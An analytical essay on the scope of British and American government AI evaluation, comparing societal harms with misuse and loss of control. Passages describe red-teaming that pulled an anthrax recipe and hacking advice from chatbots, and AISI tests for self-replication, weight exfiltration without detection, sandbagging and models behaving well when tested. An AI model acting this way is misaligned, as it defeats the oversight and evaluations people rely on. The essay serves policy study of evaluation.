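# Should government AI evaluations cover societal harms, or only misuse and loss of control?

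## What government AI evaluation is and why its scope is disputed

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model, or a product built on one, can do, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold. AI developers evaluate their own models. Since late 2023 governments have evaluated models too, through small technical bodies that concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain founded the first of these bodies, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and AISI stands for both names. Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the national standards institute, and has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

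Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The New York Times. In May 2026, the newspaper put AISI's staff at roughly 100 and its government backing at £360 million. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Few people object when a state evaluator examines misuse or loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. The disagreement is over societal harm, which is harm to groups, institutions or the distribution of goods that can arise from ordinary use, without misuse or loss of control. For example, a recruiter who relies on a model that marks down certain applicants can cause such harm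 unintentionally.

### How an evaluation works

A few months after its launch, the AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024) described four evaluation techniques, including automated capability assessments, red-teaming and agent evaluations. Automated capability assessments score a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, which makes them broad but shallow. AISI's researchers ran one with 101 microbiology questions and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In red-teaming, experts try to break a model's safeguards. The New York Times watched AISI staff do this to a chatbot that had refused to list the ingredients for making anthrax. The staff used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a step-by-step recipe. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

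The fourth technique, the human uplift evaluation, asks whether a model helps a bad actor do something that existing tools, above all a web search, would not have let them do anyway. The clean way to find out is a controlled trial. Testers recruit people with no training in, say, laboratory biology and split them at random. One group gets the internet, the other gets the internet and the model. Both attempt the same task (a harmless stand-in, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon) and experts mark the results. Uplift is then the difference between two success rates:

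uplift = P(success with search and model) − P(success with search alone)

If 10 in 100 novices succeed with search alone, and 25 in 100 succeed with search and the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model that recites a textbook perfectly might provide no uplift, because novices could already find the textbook online.

AISI's first cyber study fell short of this design because it had no comparison group of unaided people. Experts at the security firm Trail of Bits divided a cyberattack into discrete tasks and judged how models did on each. Across its early misuse work, AISI found that in many cases chatbots gave users broadly the same information as web search. Chatbots sometimes did better by coaching users through a problem, but they were also wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. These findings are about 2023 models and shouldn't be applied to current ones.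 By May 2026, The New York Times reported, AISI had found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

A societal test can work in much the same way. To find out whether a model treats job applicants equally, a tester writes a CV and makes a copy that differs only in the name, which suggests a different sex or ethnic background. The tester asks the model to score both for the same post. Because the model's answers vary between runs, the tester repeats this many times, with many CVs and posts. If a consistent gap in scores remains, the name explains it, since nothing else differs.

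AISI built a test of this kind for its launch, using career advice instead of hiring. Its staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various hobbies and school subjects, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations. They asked a model to recommend a career while playing the user's friend, as some apps do. They chose career advice because bias there could plausibly reduce someone's earnings. When a teenager who liked French and History was described as having affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The 80-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single profile that AISI chose as an illustration, and AISI said its launch demonstrations fell short of robust research.

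Both tests change one thing and measure the difference, but they make different comparisons. The uplift trial compares the model with the tools people already have, so it measures what the model adds to the danger. The paired test compares the model's treatment of one person with its treatment of another, so it doesn't show whether a human recruiter or careers adviser would have been fairer. The tests also differ in who can run them. Anyone with an account can run a paired test by sending a model two CVs, but the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, claimed that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these draw on very sensitive knowledge.

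### How governments get access to models

In Britain and the United States, developers mostly give government evaluators access to their models voluntarily. This arrangement dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 11 countries and the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to a May 2024 account by the AI Safety Institute. In the United States, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 and have since renegotiated them, so all five major American labs now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

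The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept to the same principle. It directed agencies to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It explicitly did not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

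Evaluators test models both before and after release. Testing before release, known as pre-deployment evaluation, lets the developer fix problems before the public can use the model. It suits some questions better than others. Testers can try to extract a weapons recipe from a model that has no users yet, but according to the British founding paper, evaluations of societal impacts would take place partly after release and draw on usage data and incident reports. Evaluators also cannot test everything. AISI said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model, so it chose among them by estimated risk, using the computing power used in training as one rough guide.

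Evaluators also differ in the access they receive. Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the replies, while white-box access lets them examine the model's inner workings. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, drew this distinction and warned that thorough evaluation might need more than the ordinary access companies had volunteered. Developers frequently give the American centre versions with reduced or no safeguards so that its staff can measure a model's capabilities as well as its refusals. But The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how companies trained their leading models.

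A voluntary arrangement can lapse at short notice. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them, and Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI's director told MPs that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The administration had reportedly withdrawn the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

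### What an evaluator can do with a result

AISI can act on its findings mostly by telling people about them. Its red team reports weaknesses to the developer, which tries to fix them and reports back. In one recent case, the team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The institute also briefs ministers and security agencies. It publishes some of its findings but keeps its detailed methods confidential so that developers cannot tune a model to the test.

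It cannot stop a release. The founding paper made clear that AISI is not a regulator, has no responsibility for release decisions and will not designate any system as safe. A House of Commons committee spelled out the consequences in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026): under voluntary cooperation nobody can be sure that AISI will see a model before launch or hear about an incident, or that anything will happen when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about safety. The MPs want legal powers of access and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could delay or prohibit deployment, as the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* explains. The government has not gone that far. On 1 December 2026 it was still offering companies AISI's help with independent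 evaluation, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. (The European Union's AI Office is different in kind, since it can demand information from developers and impose sanctions.)

These limits would still apply if a government widened its evaluator's scope. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when outside assessors rely on non-public information, developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. A government can add bias or election effects to its evaluator's mandate, but the developer still has to agree to any work that needs unreleased models or private usage data. A finding of bias, like a finding about anthrax, would have only the force that publicity, the company's own standards and other regulators give it.

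### The founding promise of 2023

Britain began with a wide mandate. On 2 November 2023, in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers promised that the institute would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely extreme of humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper turned this into four areas for early evaluations:

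- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biology or chemistry that a malicious user could exploit;
- societal impacts, with a list that ran from psychological effects and privacy to biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy and trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily an attacker can defeat their safeguards;
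- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself.

On paper, societal impacts had the same status as the other three areas, though the government said only that early evaluations would "likely" cover the four. Three months later the institute still had a societal impacts workstream, led by the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. In February 2025 a new government renamed the institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech (McKeon, 2025, *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*).

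The summit that launched the institute had a much narrower agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants last updated two days before the launch, confined the main discussion to misuse and loss of control. Officials called misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation real risks and said they did not mean to minimise them, but left them to existing international processes and each country's domestic policy. Within a week, the same government had chosen a narrow scope for a meeting and a broad one for an institution. These choices were consistent, because whether a particular forum should handle a problem is a separate question from how serious the problem is.

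### The question and three answers

The dispute is about what a state body that tests frontier models should test for. This is a separate question from whether societal harms matter or whether the law should regulate them. Someone can believe that biased hiring software does great damage, want strict rules against it, and still think that a team of weapons and cybersecurity specialists is the wrong team to look for it. An opponent of new regulation might still want the state to measure societal harms so that ministers know what is happening. Because staff, money and time with unreleased models are scarce, deciding a body's remit also means setting priorities, and agreeing that a harm matters does not settle which harms should come first.

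People give three main answers. The first is that the evaluator should cover only security risks, meaning misuse, loss of control and closely related dangers such as weak safeguards. Societal harms are then left to any regulators, universities or developers that take them up.

The second view is that the evaluator should test for societal harms as well as security dangers, as the British founding paper envisaged. It could still put more effort into some harms than others and use different methods for different harms.

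The third answer is to divide the work among several public bodies, each testing for the harms it knows best. *Safety first?*, a 2024 critique of AISI by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, came close to this position when it called for evaluations in specific contexts of use, carried out with each sector's regulators. Under this arrangement, the frontier evaluator could have the same tasks as under a security-only remit, but another named body would have the duty to test for the remaining harms and would need the money and access to do so.

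## Where misuse and loss of control end and societal harm begins

All three answers depend on being able to sort harms into security dangers and societal harms. A minister who writes a security-only remit has to know what it leaves out, and a government that divides the work has to tell each body which cases it covers. An anthrax recipe or a biased hiring tool is easy to sort, but a chatbot that nudges millions of voters or a faction that uses AI to take over a state is much harder.

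### The categories

Misuse requires someone who means harm, whether a lone fraudster or a foreign army, and the model does what it is told to do or tricked into doing. Loss of control can happen without anyone meaning harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". Under this strict definition, if an agent ignores an instruction and its operator switches it off, the agent has misbehaved but nobody has lost control of it. Evaluators therefore look mostly for warning signs, such as a model's ability to tell a test from real use.

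Societal harm is a looser label. Three kinds come up most often in the dispute over remits:

- **Bias** is a systematic difference in how a model depicts or treats people from different groups. It includes stereotypes, and also disparate performance, where a model simply works worse for some groups, often because its training data contained little about them.
- **Democratic erosion** is a decline in citizens' ability to inform themselves, choose their government and hold it to account. Elections may carry on as before while they decide less and less.
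- **Unequal outcomes** are differences in who gains and who loses as people use AI at scale, for instance in jobs, income or access to services.

Even an unbiased model can widen inequality. Developers commonly charge by the token, a short fragment of text. Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) point out in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* that text in a language rare in the training data can break into more tokens, so speakers of that language pay more for the same request.

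These harms are easier to tell apart by what causes them and how they develop than by their names. The cause may be an attacker, the model itself, or the combined effects of ordinary use. The harm may happen as a single event or build up slowly.

| Cause | Arrives as an event | Builds up slowly |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker | A terrorist gets help with a pathogen | A state runs a persuasion campaign for years |
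| The model | An agent escapes its operators' control | A welfare model marks down one group, claim by claim |
| The sum of ordinary use | Trading systems react to one another and crash a market | People hand over jobs and decisions until they have little influence left |

A security-only remit covers the whole top row, plus the escaping agent in the middle row. The word "security" doesn't explain this grouping. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment on the British institute's new name, noted that "security" usually implies an adversary, while "safety" covers harm in general. The Center read the institute's new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator and objected that this would miss malfunctions, comparing it to worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. The objection is right on a strict reading of "security", because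 an escaping agent has no perpetrator behind it. Defenders of a narrow remit include loss of control anyway, so they need another reason to group it with terrorism and leave out the welfare model.

### Properties of a model and effects on people

The best-known taxonomies of social impact don't support one possible reason for separating the two, which is that societal harms, unlike security dangers, can't be found by testing a model, only by studying society.

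Solaiman and colleagues divide impacts by what a tester needs to know. Some can be evaluated in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it. They list seven:

- bias, including stereotyped depictions of groups;
- the handling of hateful, violent or culturally sensitive material;
- gaps in how well the model works for different groups;
- leaks of personal information;
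- energy use and carbon emissions;
- the money needed to train and run the model;
- the pay and conditions of the people who prepare data and moderate content.

Five broader categories concern people and society, and a tester can judge them only in context. They are people's trust and autonomy; inequality, exclusion and abuse; the concentration of authority; jobs and creative work; and the environment, including gaps in access to resources.

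The paired CV test belongs at the base level. It can show that a model scores the same CV lower under one name than another. Whether fewer people with that name then get jobs depends on how many employers use the model, how much they trust it and how they hired before. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) likewise class measuring bias in a model's outputs as base-level work, but say that tying that bias to systemic discrimination takes an evaluation of society. An evaluator that only tests models could therefore do a good deal of work on societal harm, but could not assess it fully.

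Security testing has the same limitation, as a Google DeepMind framework shows. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) describes three layers of evaluation, using misinformation as an example. At the capability layer, testers ask whether a model produces false statements. At the human interaction layer, they ask whether people believe them, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output. At the systemic impact layer, they ask whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers, which depends on factors like the strength of fact-checking institutions.

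The same layers apply to a biological weapon. A set of microbiology questions tests capability, and an uplift trial tests human interaction. Whether a capable novice could then cause an outbreak depends partly on the wider system, including whether companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. Misuse therefore involves all three layers, as misinformation does. Weidinger and colleagues also call the boundaries between layers gradual. An expert's attack on a model's safeguards tests the model's capability, but the effort required also gives some evidence of how people could use the model for harm.

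Both schemes group security risks with other harms. Weidinger and colleagues list malicious use as one of six areas of harm, alongside representation, misinformation, private and hazardous information, human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Solaiman and colleagues list weaponisation and surveillance under concentration of authority. Both schemes are useful for deciding what kind of test a harm needs, but not for deciding which harms a minister should assign to which body.

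### Persuasion, welfare and companionship

If a foreign state uses a model to write thousands of tailored messages before an election, that is misuse, and a security-only remit covers it. But a popular chatbot might also lean slightly towards one party because its training data did. If 50 million voters ask it about the election and the lean changes one vote in 500, it moves 100,000 votes without anyone intending it. Weidinger and colleagues note that effects of this kind can be too small to detect in individual conversations and still matter for a whole society.

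Much of the testing would be the same in both cases. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-written content can already match human writing at changing people's beliefs in experiments. An evaluator worried about foreign campaigns would want to measure that ability by telling the model to persuade people. To find an unintended lean, the evaluator would ask the model the ordinary questions that voters ask and see which way the answers push them. A security-only evaluator could build nearly all the tools for this second test but have no mandate to run it.

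In the welfare case, a benefits agency uses a model to choose which claims to check for fraud, and the model picks out claimants with foreign-sounding names too often. A security-only remit doesn't cover this case, because there is no attacker and the model isn't disobeying anyone. If a hostile hacker had planted the same bias by tampering with the training data, the case would fall under security, even though the claimants would wait just as long for their money. An evaluator with a narrow remit would therefore have reason to look for the bias only if it suspected a culprit.

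A broad remit alone wouldn't settle the welfare case, though. Solaiman and colleagues advise testers to repeat checks for disparate performance after someone adapts a model for a high-risk task, and to take the setting into account. They also warn that lending algorithms can worsen marginalisation over time, which a one-off fairness score does not capture. An evaluator that tested only the underlying model might find the bias, or it might approve a model that goes wrong once the agency uses it.

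Emotional dependence is harder to classify. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and a small share of them show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement, according to Bengio and colleagues. One suspected contributor to harm is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users even when their beliefs are harmful. If the developer did not want this behaviour, it is a defect in the model and loosely related to loss of control, although the developer can still retrain or withdraw the model. But conversations that look identical may also come from a product that is working as intended, because its developer wants users to stay for hours.

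It doesn't help much to call heavy or unusual use "misuse". An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute observes that people hold long conversations with chatbots that wear down the models' safety training. Car makers, the essay points out, have to plan for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable use that a contract or the law may forbid. Someone who talks to a chatbot all night may be breaking its terms of service, but they are not attacking anyone. A security-only remit would reach companion apps if, say, a fraudster used one to win victims' trust. It would miss the lonely user. (Strictly speaking, harm to one user isn't societal harm either. It looks more like a matter of consumer protection, so the usual categories leave a gap here.)

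Researchers who study security dangers have also taken up this subject. The second Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, some of them from government safety institutes, lists mental health alongside cyber misuse and loss of control. It calls for real-world trials of the effects on users, with a cautious, gradual rollout as in medicine. A research agenda does not set an evaluator's remit, but this one suggests that many specialists see these problems as related.

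### Seizing power and losing it slowly

A small group could use AI to seize control of a state, a danger that *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) examines. A coup has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. Human security forces can refuse an order, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that automating them would weaken this check on governments.

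A coup of this kind is caused by misuse, so a security-only remit covers it, but the resulting harm to democracy would be about as severe as any. Misuse tests usually check whether an outsider can get past a model's safeguards. Here the plotters might run the company that sets the safeguards, or the government that runs the evaluator. To catch them, testers would have to look for hidden loyalties trained into a model and find out who can use versions without safeguards.

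The case also involves both misuse and loss of control. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that a plotter would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check, so a model with aims of its own would find it very easy to take power for itself. There is no precedent to test this argument against, but it is a good reason to keep misuse and loss of control together. It doesn't help with a slower version in which nobody plots, such as a government that lawfully buys surveillance software one year and autonomous weapons the next, until its leaders no longer depend on anyone's cooperation. Evaluators would then have no attacker to look for and could not say when the harm occurred.

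Kulveit and colleagues generalise this slow version into what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests fairly well at present because people steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people to do the work, pay taxes and staff the army. If AI takes over that work, the systems no longer need people, and people's influence over them weakens too. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true of some oil states. AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to the others, as when firms turn economic power into political influence. In the end, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens to them, an outcome Kulveit and colleagues count as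 an existential catastrophe.

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) still classifies it as "gradual loss of control", and describes it as unintentional, involving many agents and lacking a single defining event. A security-only remit therefore covers gradual disempowerment in name, but its tests miss it, because a laboratory could examine each model in turn and pass them all. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of legislation. A statistics office is better placed than a red team to collect most of these.

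*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own goal. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, job losses and rights violations have worn down trust and institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer believe any source of information cannot organise a recovery.

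A security-only evaluator would look for the ability to carry out that cyberattack, and might help prevent it, but would not look at the mass unemployment or loss of trust that made the blackout fatal. The Knight essay makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. After the levees broke, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Kasirzadeh concludes that decisive risks call for centralised control of advanced AI development, while accumulative risks call for a network of bodies that each watch a sector and share what they find.

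Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts as technologically determinist. He argues that their feedback loops only ever make things worse, and that they show societies sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, even though many movements in history have slowed or redirected a technology. The criticism has force but is a little too sweeping, since both accounts consider resistance. Kasirzadeh describes citizens resisting surveillance, though this only provokes more surveillance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that economic pressure would undermine the attempt. None of them has data that could decide the matter. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think the worst outcomes less likely, but it doesn't change which category of harm they belong to. It may even strengthen the case for measurement,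 since people can organise against a loss of influence only if they notice it.

### Whether a principled boundary survives

Neither severity nor speed draws the line correctly in these cases. Gradual disempowerment would be far worse than most cyberattacks, and a hostile state can spend years on a persuasion campaign. Novelty is a reasonable principle, but it draws a different line from the one around security. Bengio, Clare and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the previous edition had covered, but kept jobs and human autonomy, including companion apps.

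The best dividing line is probably whether there is an adversary, provided that a machine can count as one. A terrorist who meets a safeguard looks for a way round it. A model that is trying to escape oversight may do the same, and may behave well whenever it detects a test. A biased model used in welfare decisions doesn't hide its bias or adapt when tested. This difference explains why misuse and loss of control belong together, and why the people who test for them need attack skills and some secrecy. It also partly answers the Center for AI Policy's worry, because a scheming model counts as an adversary, but software that merely fails in a power station still does not.

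So a principled boundary remains, but it separates causes rather than harms. The same skewed election or wrongly delayed benefit can fall on either side, depending on its cause. Someone can defend a security-only remit on the grounds that adversaries require special methods, but it doesn't follow that harms outside the remit are minor.

A remit defined by attackers is also hard to apply before a model's release, when there is no attacker yet and evaluators can only test what the model can do. An evaluator that measures persuasive ability doesn't know whether a foreign ministry or a well-meaning product team will use it. A remit therefore has to name the abilities and behaviours to test for, even if the reasons for choosing them refer to attackers.

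Defenders of a narrow remit can reply that a boundary need not be exact to be workable. Regulators of food and of medicines may disagree about a particular vitamin pill without anyone concluding that they should merge. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that no taxonomy of social impacts is widely accepted, but when they collected social-impact evaluations, they still excluded joint testing reports from AISI and from two private evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, because these dealt with subjects such as biosecurity. A government could likewise tell its evaluator to test for deception, escape, and help with weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, then settle doubtful cases one at a time.

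This is a good answer to the claim that a blurred line is no line at all, but a weaker defence of leaving the rest alone. The doubtful cases here include the seizure of a state and the slow loss of human influence, which are much more serious than the classification of a vitamin pill. A dispute over a vitamin pill also does little damage because there are two regulators, and one of them will check the pill whichever way the decision goes. The claimants in the welfare case have that protection only if another public body has the duty, staff and access to test the model.

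## What the British and American evaluators test

When the British government narrowed AISI's remit in February 2025, it named two other programmes to deal with bias, but neither appears to test frontier models. AISI has since taken up several other societal harms under new headings. The American evaluator has focused much more on national security.

### The British renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he explained it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science committee, and in a written statement to Parliament. The letter and the statement differ on whether the institute was changing course.

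In the letter, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He used softer words in his written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), saying that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" and that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

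The letter describes what happened better than the statement, which implies that the institute had no work on bias to give up. The founding paper listed biased outputs and discrimination among the societal impacts to evaluate, and AISI built a bias test for its own launch.

Read literally, the statement also leaves AISI free to measure whether a model scores two identical CVs differently when the names on them differ, as long as its work doesn't centre on the subject. Somebody else can decide whether a gap in scores counts as discrimination. Kyle probably didn't intend such a fine distinction. But AISI is part of a government department, and since a minister's letter was enough to change its priorities, another letter could change them back.

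Kyle gave several reasons for the change. He wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and pointed to a clear rise over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He also wrote that the change matched what the public expects of such a body, but cited no evidence for this. He added that his department was addressing bias and free speech elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports developing ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely.

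As Kyle described them, neither programme examines frontier models, and neither obviously deals with freedom of speech. This is a weak division of work among public bodies. The benefits claimants in the welfare case would gain from research into remedies, but nobody would be responsible for testing the model that picked them out.

The new remit was wider in other respects. Kyle set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and told AISI to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also kept loss of control in the remit. Both texts cite the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

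### AISI's security tests

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk domains. Four are plainly about security: cyber misuse, criminal misuse, autonomous systems and "dual-use science", meaning scientific skill that could also help someone make a weapon. The published agenda omits details of the institute's dual-use science work but describes the other three security domains.

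AISI has built more than 80 automated evaluations for cyber misuse, with tasks that rise in difficulty to roughly the level of a human expert. These run quickly, which helps before a release, but they often don't show everything a model can do. So teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists also prompt the model by hand to see what a sophisticated attacker could get it to do and how little human help it needs to finish a task.

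The criminal misuse test measures how readily a model helps with crime. AISI and its government partners wrote requests for technical help, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, then reworded them to make a large set. One example asks how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. A second model grades each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial answers suggests that the developer did a poor job of training the model to refuse. It doesn't show that the advice would work. AISI also acknowledges that the tests so far have covered only text and single exchanges.

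AISI's researchers study loss of control by breaking a feared outcome into the abilities it would require and testing each one. Their benchmark for self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, has 50 tasks. In one, a model must do a legitimate job while copying out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without another AI system noticing. The researchers also study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They expect to look at several versions, including one in which a model misbehaves only once it has evidence that pre-release testing has ended.

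Other teams work on solutions. One attacks developers' safeguards, another designs ways to contain a model that may be working against its operators, and a third studies how to make models honest.

### The societal work that AISI kept

The other two domains, societal resilience and human influence, are harder to reconcile with a security-only remit. AISI described societal resilience as a new research activity for 2025, so it began this work in the same year that it dropped "Safety" from its name. The agenda defines the subject as risks that emerge when people use frontier AI widely and it interacts with the economy and society. The team's plan is to track how such risks develop, including:

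- widespread overreliance on AI systems;
- unstable markets or communications when many AI agents interact;
- harm to health or security from unreliable answers;
- threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market;
- risks to critical infrastructure that has AI built into its core systems;
- the effects of AI-generated content on a mass scale.

None of these requires an attacker or a disobedient model. Several resemble gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence that laboratory tests of single models would miss. The third and fifth also partly address the Center for AI Policy's worry that a security institute would ignore ordinary malfunctions.

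The team can't pursue all of this equally. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* sets out four starting priorities for it: overreliance on AI for critical decisions, such as running an energy grid; emotional dependence on chatbots and companions; fraud and other crime; and instability in the financial system. A longer list of subjects the team is interested in monitoring includes the labour market, the information ecosystem, and AI in education, healthcare and justice. The institute therefore treats fraud both as criminal misuse and as a problem of societal resilience.

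The team studies who uses AI and for what, including uses that employers haven't approved. It collects data, interviews people, observes AI in the field and runs experiments on how people use it, so most of its work is unlike a model evaluation. It also gives grants to outside researchers and reports its risk assessments to the government.

Work on human influence is closer to conventional testing. The agenda covers overt persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and influence that users don't notice "for commercial or political ends". The last item includes influence by a companion app whose developer wants users to stay for hours.

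The researchers mostly run laboratory studies with human participants. In one, a player acting as a detective chats with a second player and tries to work out that player's gender. The second player is told either to be honest or to deceive. A chatbot can take either role, so over repeated rounds the researchers can compare how well people and AI systems read and mislead others. They can also test whether some groups of people are easier to deceive.

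AISI justifies this game partly on security grounds, because a model might have to deceive its operators before it could escape their control. The study can therefore serve both a narrow remit and a broad one. The team also surveyed more than a thousand people about human-like behaviour in chatbots, and most of the British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. This finding could help a minister write consumer rules, but it has little to do with national security.

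### What Britain dropped

This work still covers part of the 2023 list of societal impacts. It addresses psychological effects by studying emotional dependence, and some effects on democracy through research on persuasion and on mass AI-generated content. None of the six domains covers biased outputs, systemic discrimination or privacy, although AISI does study whether models can extract personal information by manipulating people.

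For its launch, AISI tested whether a chatbot would steer a teenager towards a different job if the parents' occupations changed. Its current agenda again includes career advice, along with advice on health and relationships, but the researchers now plan to study whether such advice improves or harms users' wellbeing. They could find that a teenager was happy with the chatbot's recommendation, and would have no reason to check whether it gave a better one to a child from a richer family.

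Unequal outcomes have also largely disappeared from the agenda, even though it lists the labour market. It treats changes in employment as a possible threat to economic stability, so a study designed around stability might well find no problem if AI moved income from one group of workers to another while total employment held steady.

Bias could come back into scope through the societal resilience team, which gives special attention to sectors that most affect people's lives, especially where people encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. Benefits claimants are in this position. The team could study a benefits agency's model as a source of unreliable decisions and count its mistakes, but Kyle's letter would discourage it from asking whether those mistakes fell mostly on claimants with foreign-sounding names.

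It is hard to tell how much of AISI's effort goes to societal work, because the agenda does not break down staff or money by domain. The AI Security Institute's description of its organisation lists human influence and societal resilience as examples of its research areas. It also names Chris Summerfield, who led the old societal impacts workstream, as research director, so some of the expertise evidently remained after the renaming.

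However, the government is directing new money and political attention towards security. AISI has £66 million a year, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million. Ministers said the wider package was needed for resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Twelve days earlier, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said that AISI would help develop ways to contain incidents caused by AI agents. He also promised to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover loss-of-control risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported.

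### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The American institute also began with "safety" in its name. The Biden administration set it up at NIST and in 2024 added a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations to advise on measurement standards for AI safety. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI allowed NIST to examine their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

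On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI, issued in October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, federal policy has since shifted from AI safety, which includes aligning systems with human values, towards protecting AI and other systems from threats such as cyberattacks.

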